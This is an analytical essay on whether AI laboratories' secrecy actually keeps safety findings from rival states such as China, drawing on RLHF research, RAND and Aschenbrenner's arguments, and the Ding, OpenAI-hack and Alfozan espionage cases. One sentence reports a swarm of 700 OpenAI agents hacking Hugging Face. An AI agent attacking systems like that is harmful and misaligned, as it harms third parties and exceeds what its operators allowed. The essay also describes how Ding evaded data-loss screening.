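# Whether AI Laboratories' Secrecy Keeps Safety Findings from Rival States

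## The argument for withholding safety findings from rival states

Frontier laboratories, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. They also study how the models fail, how much harm they could do and how to make them safer. The laboratories publish only part of this work, and people in the United States disagree about how much they should disclose. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025) describes a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a federal rule requiring laboratories to disclose their safety evaluations and their plans for reducing risk.

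One objection to such rules is that they could help rival states, above all China. Chinese developers can read whatever an American laboratory publishes, and research meant to make AI safer may also help them make it more powerful. On this view, a laboratory that withholds its findings protects its country's lead. The argument assumes that rivals can't obtain unpublished findings. But a laboratory can choose not to publish a finding without guarding it well, and the finding is still stored on its servers and known to its employees.

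### Four kinds of safety finding

A safety finding is a result about how an AI system fails, how dangerous it is, or how to make it safer. The term covers test results, incident analyses, training methods and safeguard designs. Some of these would be much more useful to a rival than others.

*Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites an evaluation in which the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refused requests for help with biological weapons less reliably than American models do. Readers of that result learn that the model has a weakness, but not how to build a better model. However, the questions used in such a test can be more sensitive than the score.

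An incident analysis explains how a failure happened. In July 2026 a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on computers on their own) hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. An analysis of such an event would describe how the agents reached their target, what they were pursuing and which controls failed to stop them. Other companies could use it to check their own controls, but an attacker could also use it to look for the same gaps.

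A training method is a procedure for changing how a model behaves. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is explained below.

Safeguard designs concern the protections around a model. For example, engineers have proposed protecting models from unauthorised access with hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant devices that store cryptographic keys. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) argue in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that rival countries could develop common standards for such protections while each company keeps its specific measures confidential. The worry about publishing a safeguard is that a rival will find a way round it, whereas with a training method it is that the rival will adopt it.

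### Why a more reliable model is also a more useful one

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text on web pages, rather than to follow a user's instructions. Without further training, it often invents facts, produces abusive text or ignores the request. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the model on people's ratings of its answers.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several of the model's own answers to the same prompt, and the researchers used these rankings to train a separate reward model to predict how much a person would like an answer. Finally, the language model produced new answers,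 the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the language model to raise its scores. The training used only about 13,000 prompts for the written answers, 33,000 for the rankings and 31,000 for the last step.

The contractors preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the learned numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When the models were the same size, they preferred the trained one 85% of the time. On tasks that called for answers based only on text the user supplied, the trained model made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. When asked to be respectful, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs, but the researchers found no significant improvement in bias.

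A model that invents facts half as often is both safer to rely on and a better product, because it is more likely to do what the user wanted. Bucknall and colleagues use the term "capability externalities" for performance gains that accompany safety gains. Part of the improvement OpenAI found came from imitating the written answers, before any reinforcement learning. The trained models also did worse than GPT-3 at first on several public tests of language ability, though the researchers greatly reduced this loss by mixing some of the original training back in. RLHF made the models more useful rather than more knowledgeable or better at reasoning. But usefulness is what a company sells and what a ministry or an army would buy.

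The method also doesn't depend on whose wishes it serves. Ouyang and colleagues point out that their procedure fits the model to the preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not to human values in general. Another developer can hire different raters and fit a model to their preferences instead.

### The case for secrecy

*How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American policy research organisation RAND, gives a strong version of the case for caution. It discusses cooperation between governments and experts rather than publication, but most of its reasons apply to publication too, because China can read openly published papers without giving anything in return.

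RAND describes several ways in which safety work can feed into capability. RLHF does so directly, since a developer can use it to reward a model for answers that favour freedom and equality, or just as easily for answers that follow Communist Party ideology. A set of tasks that measures whether a model can help with cyberattacks could also be used to train a model in them. Basic research contributes most slowly. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study how models work internally, largely hoping to certify that a model is safe, but in a few cases their discoveries have inspired new designs that are more efficient and no safer. Efficiency matters especially to Chinese developers because American export controls limit their access to advanced chips.

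RAND makes a further argument for withholding, which applies even to research that improves only safety. Better "seatbelts and brakes" can lead a driver to go faster. If Chinese developers could make their systems more robust and controllable, Chinese institutions would be more willing to use them in strategically important fields, including the military. Wider use could harm the United States by making China a stronger competitor. It could also put systems into military use that are somewhat safer than before but still unreliable, and one of them might set off a crisis. Or it could lead to a catastrophic accident with effects beyond China's borders.

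The analogy has a precedent in nuclear history. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues note that this was possible because the early versions were simple enough to explain without giving away sensitive weapons information. Yet American officials hesitated to share the devices with Pakistan. According to RAND, they feared that better control over launch would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness, raising the total risk.

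There is some evidence that distrust of AI holds China's military back from using it. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) examines 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 on obstacles to military AI, many of them by officers of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) or engineers in the defence industry. The articles describe AI systems as hard to explain, hard to control and unreliable, and at least one explicitly urges caution in applying AI to war. Methods that fixed these faults would remove a reason for hesitating. CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, adds that misalignment, in which a system pursues goals other than the intended ones, may get worse as systems become more capable. If so, methods for preventing it would become more useful to any armed force with each new generation of models.

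The PLA has not waited for these faults to be fixed, however. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 public requests for bids on AI-related work that the PLA issued in 2023 and 2024. The PLA wanted help with targeting, tracking ships and submarines, making command decisions and generating deepfakes. Most of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which looks more like experimentation than mass deployment. A foreign safety finding might therefore affect how widely and confidently the PLA fields AI, but it would hardly determine whether the PLA tries. The Chinese authors whom Bresnick read also fear that untrustworthy systems could start or escalate a war, and an American would have reason to want that fault corrected.

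RAND argues that withholding an insight from China could matter even if it gains American laboratories only a few months' lead, especially if progress at the leading laboratories at some point became much faster. It acknowledges some truth in the objection that Chinese researchers are highly skilled and will probably discover most of what American researchers discover, so withholding may only delay them.

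RAND still favours talks, but on less technical subjects, such as risk management and incident reporting, which would give away fewer technical details. Bucknall and colleagues similarly judge that it would be easier to cooperate on shared protocols and verification methods than on joint testing or shared infrastructure. American policy has since moved some way in this direction. In September 2026, The Straits Times reports, the United States proposed a system through which it and China would notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security.

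Others, such as MacCarthy and Schonander, would share more. They argue that more precise common safety practices with China are in America's interest, since a cyberattack that shut down much of Chinese manufacturing would hurt the world economy. But even people who want laboratories to publish more tend to allow exceptions. The essay *On closed-door AI safety research* criticises laboratories for hoarding safety work but accepts that they may legitimately withhold dual-use results. The disagreement is mostly about how many findings fall under that exception.

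### Aschenbrenner's argument for locking down the laboratories

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more sweeping argument for secrecy in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. He expected AI to become decisive in military competition before the end of the decade, and concluded that the laboratories' secrets deserve the same protection as the blueprints of a bomber or a nuclear submarine. These secrets include the model weights, which are the learned numbers that make up a trained model and let whoever holds them run it, and what he calls algorithmic secrets, the technical breakthroughs behind new models. He estimated that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result by roughly a factor of three each year, so a few years of well-kept secrets could give the side that has them the equivalent of ten or even a hundred times more computing power.

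One reason he wants the United States to have a lead is safety. He writes that a lead of one or two years would give it time to spend several months making a very powerful system safe, while a lead of one or two months would not. This supports guarding whatever produces the lead. It applies to a safety finding only when the finding is also a breakthrough in capability, as RLHF arguably was, so it gives no reason to hide the fact that a model failed a test.

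Aschenbrenner also sharply disputes the assumption that the laboratories' secrets are safe. He describes companies in which thousands of people have access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks or internal barriers, and in which employees discuss their work at parties. He thinks the secrets could be protected in principle, because perhaps only a few dozen people need to know how a given breakthrough works in detail, and because some trading firms keep secrets that a rival could learn in an hour's conversation. But he predicted that, with security as it was, the laboratories would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in mid-2026, but without a public record of successful espionage, outsiders have no good way of judging whether he was right.

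Arnold is alarmed about espionage but still favours disclosure. He argues that transparency rules do nothing to stop Chinese spies, and he proposes regulating models according to their risk. For models of intermediate risk, he would require transparency and safety evaluations, and have the state enforce secrecy for the weights and new algorithms. He would make the models themselves and the methods of building them state secrets only if the models were high-risk.

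### Three conditions

Withholding a safety finding from a rival state does some good only if the rival could use the finding and does not steal it, learn it from the laboratory's products, or discover it independently. If the rival gets the finding in any of these ways, it has it despite the withholding. If the rival could not have used the finding, publishing it would have done no harm.

How long a finding stays secret matters as much as whether it can be kept secret at all. A finding gives its holder an advantage until others discover it or something better replaces it, and theft can end that advantage sooner. A few months of secrecy may be enough for RAND's argument to hold, but only if the laboratory can keep the finding secret that long.

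Convictions of employees, intrusions that a company admits and leaks of internal discussions all count against the belief that rivals do not steal findings, but how much they count depends on what was taken. A stolen chip design shows that a company's security failed, but not that a safety finding was taken. The belief would be supported if independent experts judged a laboratory's protection sufficient against a state's intelligence service, a standard for which RAND has published grades. If a laboratory's defences stop journalists and academics but not spies, secrecy keeps findings from the public but not from the rival.

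Rivals can learn without theft. One way is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a competitor's model. The Straits Times reports that in September 2026 three American agencies accused six Chinese firms of doing this in "malicious campaigns", a charge China called groundless. Rivals also do their own research. *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (The Korea Times, 2026) cites figures from the research group Concordia AI, according to which the monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. This is weak evidence that rivals reach withheld findings on their own, because the papers may not contain anything that American laboratories were keeping back. A dated Chinese result that matched an unpublished American one would be much stronger evidence. Evidence against the claim would be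 a finding that a laboratory disclosed after a long delay and that nobody outside had reached in the meantime.

Whether a rival state can use a safety finding depends mostly on the kind of finding. Any company able to train a large model can apply a new training method, but a description of a fault found only in one company's network is of little use to a developer and very useful to a hacker. The PLA's requests for bids show demand for military AI. Willingness to act on safety research is harder to establish. According to the Concordia figures in The Korea Times, only five of China's ten leading developers reported safety test results alongside any release over the past year. The other five may do little testing, or they may test without reporting the results, as American companies sometimes do.

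Undetected theft leaves no public record, so further searching cannot reveal how much of it there is. The thieves in detected cases were also probably less careful or less skilled than those who got away. Aschenbrenner cites the indictment of a Google engineer who escaped immediate detection by copying files into a note-taking application and converting them to PDFs. In his reading, the engineer came under suspicion only because of other blunders, such as promptly starting companies in China. But a lack of recorded cases does not prove that theft is occurring. Situational Awareness quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who says he assumes that China downloads all American AI research every night, and it is hard to imagine a public document that would refute this. Known cases can establish that theft happens and how, but they give only a minimum for its extent.

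## The Google engineer convicted of taking AI secrets for China

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage for the benefit of China. It was the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Less than seven months later the trial judge threw out the espionage counts and left only the theft counts. Regardless of whom Ding meant to benefit, the court papers and testimony show in unusual detail how confidential documents left the parent company of a frontier laboratory.

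### How Ding copied the documents

Ding moved from China to California in 2010 for a master's degree and worked for two chip-design firms before Google hired him in 2019. He wrote software that helped graphics processing units (GPUs), chips widely used to train AI models, run efficiently in Google's supercomputing data centres. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), this job entitled him to read confidential documents about the data centres.

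From 2020 Ding was also talking to a recruiter about jobs in China, according to an account of the trial in The Wire China, a news magazine. The recruiter eventually introduced him to Yuan Ye, the chairman of the Beijing start-up Rongshu, who wanted a chief technology officer. Ding spoke to Yuan in May 2022. On 21 May he uploaded 129 files of Google material to a personal account, and by the end of July he had uploaded nearly 600.

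His method was simple. He copied text and screenshots from Google's internal documents into the Apple Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded those to his own Google Drive. He kept this up until the spring of 2023. (The indictment dates the last upload to 2 May, while prosecutors at the trial spoke of April.)

Rongshu offered him the post in June 2022 at 100,000 yuan a month, then about $14,800. He spent the winter in China and joined meetings to raise money for the company. He left Rongshu in April 2023 and then founded his own start-up, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, to build software that makes thousands of AI chips work together as one supercomputer. He didn't tell Google about either company. When he applied to MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up incubator, he listed a Google vice-president he had never met as a reference, with an email address Ding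 had set up, according to prosecutors. He presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing on 24 November 2023. A few days later he sent colleagues a document about Google's computing platform that contained the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

### What he took

Published counts of the stolen material vary, partly because they measure different things. The government put the total at 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Prosecutors claimed 105 of those documents as trade secrets, and 2,425 pages contained alleged secrets. The Justice Department's figure of more than two thousand pages comes from that page count.

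The indictment sorts the secrets into seven categories. They cover the design and instruction sets of the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a chip that Google developed for AI, and the machines and larger systems that Google builds from it. They also cover Google's GPU systems, a custom network card, and the software that lets thousands of chips communicate and share work. All seven concern the hardware and software that Google uses to train and run its models, and none is safety research. No report of the trial mentions safety research among the remaining pages either.

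The two sides disagreed about how useful the documents were. Experts for the prosecution testified that the documents would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" of a supercomputer that Google had spent more than ten years building, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). An expert for the defence, Steve Novak, found it very implausible that anyone could rebuild even parts of the system from the 105 documents. The jury decided that Ding had stolen trade secrets, but it didn't have to decide whether he could have built a supercomputer with them.

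The prosecution and defence also disagreed about how well Google had guarded the material. According to the indictment, only employees whose work related to the subject could reach the trade secrets. Ding's lawyers told the jury that more than 160,000 employees could open many of the 105 documents, that some carried no confidentiality notice and that Google had already published part of the information in patents. They argued that Google's protection was too weak for the documents to count as trade secrets, and the jury rejected that argument. But a company can meet the legal standard of reasonable protection and still let many people read a document. If the defence's figure is roughly right, Google withheld these designs from the public but did not restrict them to a small group.

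### Why Google's monitoring missed him

On paper, Google had many of the controls expected of a large technology company. It logged data transfers out of its network, required two-factor authentication, and limited network access for employees travelling in China. It also had an alert for when an employee's badge and login appeared in different places.

At the trial, Google's security staff explained why none of this had caught the copying. One monitoring system records about 3 trillion data points a day, and another records six million uploads and downloads. Ding's files were also hard to recognise because, when he pasted text into his notes, he stripped out details that the screening software uses to spot sensitive material, such as the authors' identifiers and the internal folder the document came from.

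Google first noticed a problem in December 2023, when Ding, then in China, uploaded another 66 files to a second personal account. Some of them contained information about Google employees, so the company suspected he was about to change jobs and recruit colleagues. On 8 December an investigator, Bradley Fuller, questioned him by video. Ding said he had no plans to leave and had saved the files as evidence of his work. He signed a statement that he had permanently deleted all non-public Google information, and Fuller, who did not know Ding had uploaded more than 1,000 files earlier, closed the case. Later that month Ding downloaded the stolen documents to his own computer.

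Google also failed to notice that Ding was abroad. He had asked an intern to scan his badge at the office, and The Wire China reports that Google did not flag the mismatch between the locations of his badge and laptop, although it had an alert for such mismatches.

Around 29 December 2023, someone outside Google told the company that Ding had appeared in Beijing as the head of Zhisuan. Who told the company is not publicly known. The security team cut off his access within about an hour. Investigators then searched records of his network activity and found the uploads, which had begun just over 19 months earlier. By that time Ding had resigned and booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January 2024. The FBI searched his house on 6 January.

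Nicholas Eftimiades, a former American defence intelligence official who tracks Chinese espionage cases, called Google's work against insider threats "horrific". The logs contained the evidence, but investigators looked for it only once they had reason to suspect Ding. This largely supports Aschenbrenner's view that Ding's own blunders gave him away. Google might never have noticed an engineer who copied the same files, resigned quietly and waited a year before founding a company.

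### What prosecutors had to prove

Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024 with four counts of trade-secret theft. In February 2025 they expanded the charges to seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, one of each for every category of secret.

For the theft counts, prosecutors had to show that the information was secret, that Google had taken reasonable measures to protect it and that it was valuable because it was secret. Economic espionage also requires that the thief intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. The maximum sentence is 15 years for each count of espionage and 10 years for each count of theft.

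Ding asked the court to dismiss the espionage charges, arguing that no government had sponsored or coordinated what he did. Judge Vince Chhabria refused because the statute does not require a government to have done so, Courthouse News reported. So even if the espionage convictions had survived, they would not have shown that China directed Ding.

Most of the evidence that he meant to benefit the Chinese government came from the autumn of 2023. In November he circulated a presentation that cited national policies for developing AI. He met Lingang Group, a state-owned enterprise in Shanghai, and reported that it was willing to invest 10 million yuan. His list of prospective customers included a state-owned supercomputing company and a government ministry's think tank. An internal memo from December described plans to sell to government agencies and universities.

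In December he also applied to a talent programme in Shanghai. According to the indictment, the Chinese government sponsors such programmes to encourage researchers abroad to bring their knowledge to China, offering salaries, research funds or laboratory space in return. Ding wrote that his product would help China's computing infrastructure be "on par with the international level".

Ding's lawyers said that, like many Silicon Valley engineers, he was preparing to start a company before leaving his employer. They described the files as personal notes he kept to remember his work. They said the jury would hear no evidence that he had used the technology to harm Google, that it was military, or that he had passed it to the Communist Party. On 29 January 2026, after deliberating for less than three hours, the jury found him guilty on all 14 counts.

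### The acquittal, the sentence and the appeals

Chhabria doubted the espionage counts mainly because of timing. Ding had copied the files between May 2022 and April 2023, but the evidence of his dealings with Chinese state bodies dated from September 2023 onwards. Prosecutors replied that a jury could reasonably infer that he had planned this from the beginning. They also pointed to his downloads in December 2023, when he was already seeking government support. Courthouse News reported that at a hearing in May 2026, the judge said he didn't understand how moving material Ding had already stolen to another medium could count as theft. In June he added that prosecutors had not presented the downloads to the jury as a theft of trade secrets.

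He upheld the theft convictions that month, citing "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had intended to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to the legal news service MLex (2026). On 20 August he acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. In passages quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he wrote that nothing at the trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding intended to give secrets to anyone in it. He found the evidence suggested only that by late 2023 Ding had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

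On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months minus one day in prison, two years of supervised release and more than $189,000 in restitution. The standard range was zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, but Chhabria thought it did not fully reflect the seriousness of the theft. Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement.

The Justice Department is appealing the acquittal, according to the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. A higher court could restore the espionage convictions, but it would rule on what Ding intended, not on whether China had recruited him.

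In April 2025, Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. If he is right, court records probably overstate China's share of detected thefts.

### Whether anyone in China used the documents

No public record shows that anyone in China built anything from the files. According to The Wire China, prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had forwarded the alleged secrets to anybody, or even that he had opened the notes after uploading them. In April 2023, when he had almost finished copying, the investment firm Sinovation Ventures turned down his and Yuan's pitch because it lacked technical detail. If Ding had been sharing Google's designs freely, he could have supplied that detail. Zhisuan had only two full-time employees and one part-time employee, and Ding had incorporated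 it about three months before the FBI came to his door.

This lack of evidence means more than it would in most suspected thefts, because investigators searched his devices and the accounts that held the files, and prosecutors had many of his messages. A transfer through those channels would probably have left a trace, though copies he handed over in person or explanations he gave in meetings in Beijing might not have. At least one explanation did reach a Chinese company, MiraclePlus. It asked applicants for a product demonstration, and Ding sent a video in which, prosecutors say, he was explaining technology that Google had built. Records from his laptop showed that a MiraclePlus executive had opened the video.

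The American government went further than its prosecutors on 19 October 2026, when the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three linked firms. According to the Associated Press, the department said that Zhisuan had "knowingly engaged in, or benefitted from" significant theft of trade secrets. A company could fit that description because its founder had stolen the files, even if its engineers never used them. MiraclePlus denies having invested in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* (2026), but the indictment describes a signed agreement that gave an affiliated company 7% of Zhisuan in exchange for capital. The Straits Times also reports that Zhisuan developed a software platform for training AI models, whereas the indictment mentions only a proposal to develop one. China's commerce ministry said that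 the country's achievements in AI had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets, but it would presumably have said this whether or not it was true.

### From chip designs to safety findings

Ding's way of copying would work on almost any document. An analysis of a failed safety test is also text and images on a company's internal network, and it's usually much shorter than a chip's specifications. At a company with the monitoring Google had in 2022, an employee allowed to read such an analysis could have taken it in an afternoon. The case doesn't show that anyone has tried this, or how easy it would be today or at a laboratory that lets fewer people read its findings.

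Ding's commercial motive also matters. He worked on data centres, took documents about them and tried to sell a data-centre product. A new training method would have been just as attractive to someone like him, and perhaps easier to use elsewhere, because it is not tied to one company's machines. One Chinese company had turned him down because Google builds so much of its own infrastructure that its engineers might struggle at other firms. A report that a model failed a test would have given him nothing to pitch to investors. An intelligence service might still want such a report, but Ding's choice of documents is not evidence of what a service would look for.

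As far as the evidence shows, Ding acted for himself and without a state's help, which makes him a far weaker opponent than the best-resourced attackers that RAND considers. Google still failed to notice his main thefts for more than a year and a half. The same controls seem unlikely to have stopped an employee whom a foreign intelligence service had trained to avoid his mistakes. This is a reason to doubt that Google could have kept a document from a determined state in those years just by not publishing it, though it isn't evidence that a state obtained one.

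Employees can also take some findings with them without copying anything. In August 2022 Yuan asked Ding to tell Rongshu's software team about Google's internal document library and whether confidentiality rules applied. Ding replied that the rules covered the documents but not a person's knowledge once they had left the job. A court might not accept that distinction, but it matters in practice. Nobody can memorise thousands of pages of chip specifications, but an engineer who has worked with a training method can explain its main steps in a conversation, which software that monitors uploads would not detect.

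## Two exposures of OpenAI's internal discussions, in 2023 and 2026

Researchers discuss most safety findings before anyone writes them up. A researcher notices that a model behaves oddly in a test and mentions it in a message or a meeting, and colleagues argue about the cause. They may write a formal report weeks later, or never. Software that looks for copied files, like Google's, does little to protect a finding before a report exists.

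Outsiders know of two cases in which OpenAI's internal conversations were exposed. In 2023 a hacker read a forum where employees discussed the company's technology. In 2026 prosecutors accused an engineer of hiding a recording device in a conference room.

### The hacker in the employee forum

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details of its AI designs from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technologies. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Two unnamed people gave this account to the New York Times, whose article The Star reprinted as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too*.

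The article doesn't explain how the hacker got in, how long they could read the forum or which discussions they saw, so it is unclear whether they read any safety findings. Employees discussing a new model would naturally mention its faults, but the two people spoke only of design details. Some findings concern both safety and design, since a training method like RLHF is part of a model's design and a way of making it safer.

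OpenAI's executives told the staff about the intrusion at a company-wide meeting in April 2023. They did not tell the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. The New York Times first reported it on 4 July 2024.

The two people said the executives saw no need for a public announcement because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They said the executives also did not think national security was at stake, because they believed the hacker was a private person with no known links to any foreign state.

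Little public evidence supports that belief. The article attributes it to the executives through two anonymous people and reports no evidence behind it. OpenAI may have had good grounds, for instance if it had worked out who the hacker was. But finding no ties to a foreign government does not rule them out, and OpenAI did not ask the FBI, which knows far more about foreign hacking groups than a private company does. Even a hacker working alone could have sold or passed on the material. Nothing public shows that a state obtained it, but the executives' belief is weak evidence that none did.

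The theft may not have mattered much at the time. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the New York Times in 2024 that her company's latest technology would probably not be hugely harmful if someone else had it, though it might speed up a bad actor's work later. Meta was giving its designs away. Whatever advantage the stolen details gave in early 2023, newer methods have probably overtaken most of them.

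### Aschenbrenner's memo and dismissal

Some employees took the breach more seriously than the executives did. They feared that China or another adversary could steal the company's technology in the same way, and they questioned how much OpenAI cared about security.

One of them was Aschenbrenner, then a technical programme manager working to prevent future AI from causing serious harm. After the breach he sent the board a memo arguing that OpenAI was not doing enough to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. He later made the same complaint publicly in Situational Awareness.

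OpenAI dismissed him in the spring of 2024. By his account, the company said he had leaked other information, but its real motive was political. Liz Bourgeois, a spokesperson, said OpenAI appreciated the concerns he had raised but that they "did not lead to his separation", and that the company disagreed with many of the claims he had made since. The technology publication The Information had reported that the alleged leak was to journalists, according to *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024). The public evidence doesn't settle whether the alleged leak was the real reason for his dismissal.

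A similar dispute arose in October 2026. OpenAI said it had fired three researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for breaking its rules on handling sensitive information, according to CNA's *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested by FBI for planting covert recording device*. The three published a letter arguing that such abrupt dismissals could discourage researchers from raising safety concerns. To keep employees' conversations from spies, a company needs rules on what they may repeat, but those rules can also deter employees from warning the public.

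It is unclear what OpenAI changed because of the 2023 breach. According to The Star's reprint, by mid-2024 the company was tightening the security of its technical operations and had created a Safety and Security Committee, whose members included Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former head of the National Security Agency. But the article does not link either step to the breach, and the committee's task was to consider the risks of future technologies. OpenAI's head of security, Matt Knight, said the company had begun investing in security years before it released ChatGPT.

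OpenAI could not hire only Americans, because federal and California law forbid it to exclude people based on nationality. Knight said the company needed the best people available, even though this "comes with some risks".

### The device behind the television

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. OpenAI concluded that it had been there since about 28 September, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). The department, summarizing the criminal complaint, says that people in the room often discussed proprietary research, product plans, technical progress and the company's dealings with governments.

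The device was a thumb-sized circuit board with a microphone, a camera sensor and a memory card. Amazon sold the model for $24, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man* (2026). The device's contents were encrypted, and OpenAI's investigators recovered no files from the card.

OpenAI said its own AI models helped it trace the device to Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer and U.S. permanent resident who had joined the company in July 2025. He worked on the product team, according to The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026). Only executives and their assistants could book the room, and prosecutors say he had no authority to enter it. The room had no camera, but cameras elsewhere in the office filmed him nearby on several dates. OpenAI then installed a camera in the room, and the complaint alleges that it filmed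 him checking behind the television in early October.

Prosecutors also rely on what he allegedly typed. He is said to have asked a workplace tool where OpenAI's leaders held meetings and where the company met outside partners. Between 24 and 30 September, someone using a chatbot account associated with his wife asked how to build a continuous audio recorder, listen to it remotely and encrypt its memory card, according to Hindustan Times' *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device*. Some prompts concerned the identification number of the device OpenAI found.

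Business Today's *Spy device in OpenAI office?* reports that investigators found a similar device in Alfozan's bag, and that OpenAI claimed to have evidence that he meant to plant more in sensitive parts of its offices. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI fired him the same day. He, his wife and another relative had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia. His lawyer at the time, William Pernik, said that Alfozan had booked his flight in advance and that the allegations were completely out of character.

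### One charge and hundreds of recordings

The indictment of 27 October accuses Alfozan of intercepting oral communications, not of trade-secret theft or economic espionage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings*. He has pleaded not guilty to this single count, which carries a maximum sentence of five years, and no court has convicted him. Prosecutors have not charged him with acting for a foreign government. A jury could convict him on the interception count without deciding how valuable the conversations were or whether he meant anyone else to hear them.

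The most detailed allegations come from prosecutors' 23 November filing opposing his release on bail. They said they had found hundreds of audio files on his personal computer, including dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings or conversations from throughout September. Many of these involved what "may be trade secrets", according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says*. He appeared to have sorted the files by date, renamed them by content and transcribed some with AI. At least some seemed to be on Dropbox, a file-sharing service. His phone held a photograph of a confidential document setting out partnership terms between OpenAI and another company.

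The recordings ran to more than 160 hours and included at least one meeting between OpenAI and representatives of an unnamed foreign government, according to a Financial Times report retold by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 in *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*. Antena 3 adds that Alfozan repeatedly asked Codex, an OpenAI tool, about the company's meetings with the Saudi communications ministry and with Humain, an AI company backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund.

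Prosecutors say Alfozan was in frequent contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government while making the recordings. One was the communications minister, Abdullah Alswaha, who attended a round table Alfozan hosted in San Francisco in September. A representative of the royal family allegedly offered Alfozan a chance to join an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia, according to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*. Prosecutors also said he had opened a folder called "Saudi Gov Docs".

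These contacts may have an innocent explanation. Alfozan was a well-known Saudi engineer in Silicon Valley and a partner in a Riyadh venture-capital firm, and he had said on a podcast that he hoped to return home eventually. Someone in that position would probably know Saudi officials whether or not he was passing them anything. His lawyers deny that he has covert ties to the government and describe him as an over-curious tinkerer.

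In Ding's case, the evidence of dealings with state bodies dated from months after he copied the files, which was a large part of why Judge Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions. Alfozan's alleged contacts took place in the same weeks as the recordings, which makes it easier to suspect a connection, but prosecutors would still need evidence of what he intended. The Dropbox uploads could have been meant to share the recordings or simply to back them up, and prosecutors have not publicly alleged that anyone else opened them.

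Magistrate Judge Alex Tse refused bail on 19 October, although the Saudi consulate in Los Angeles had offered to pay it and to refuse Alfozan travel documents. In November Chhabria, who is also handling this case, questioned whether Alfozan should stay in custody unless the government disclosed evidence that might support a more serious charge. The defence then filed a new motion for release. According to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), the defence argued that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence for the theory that he was stealing trade secrets or the speculation that he was a Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that the defence had wrongly presumed their investigation was complete.

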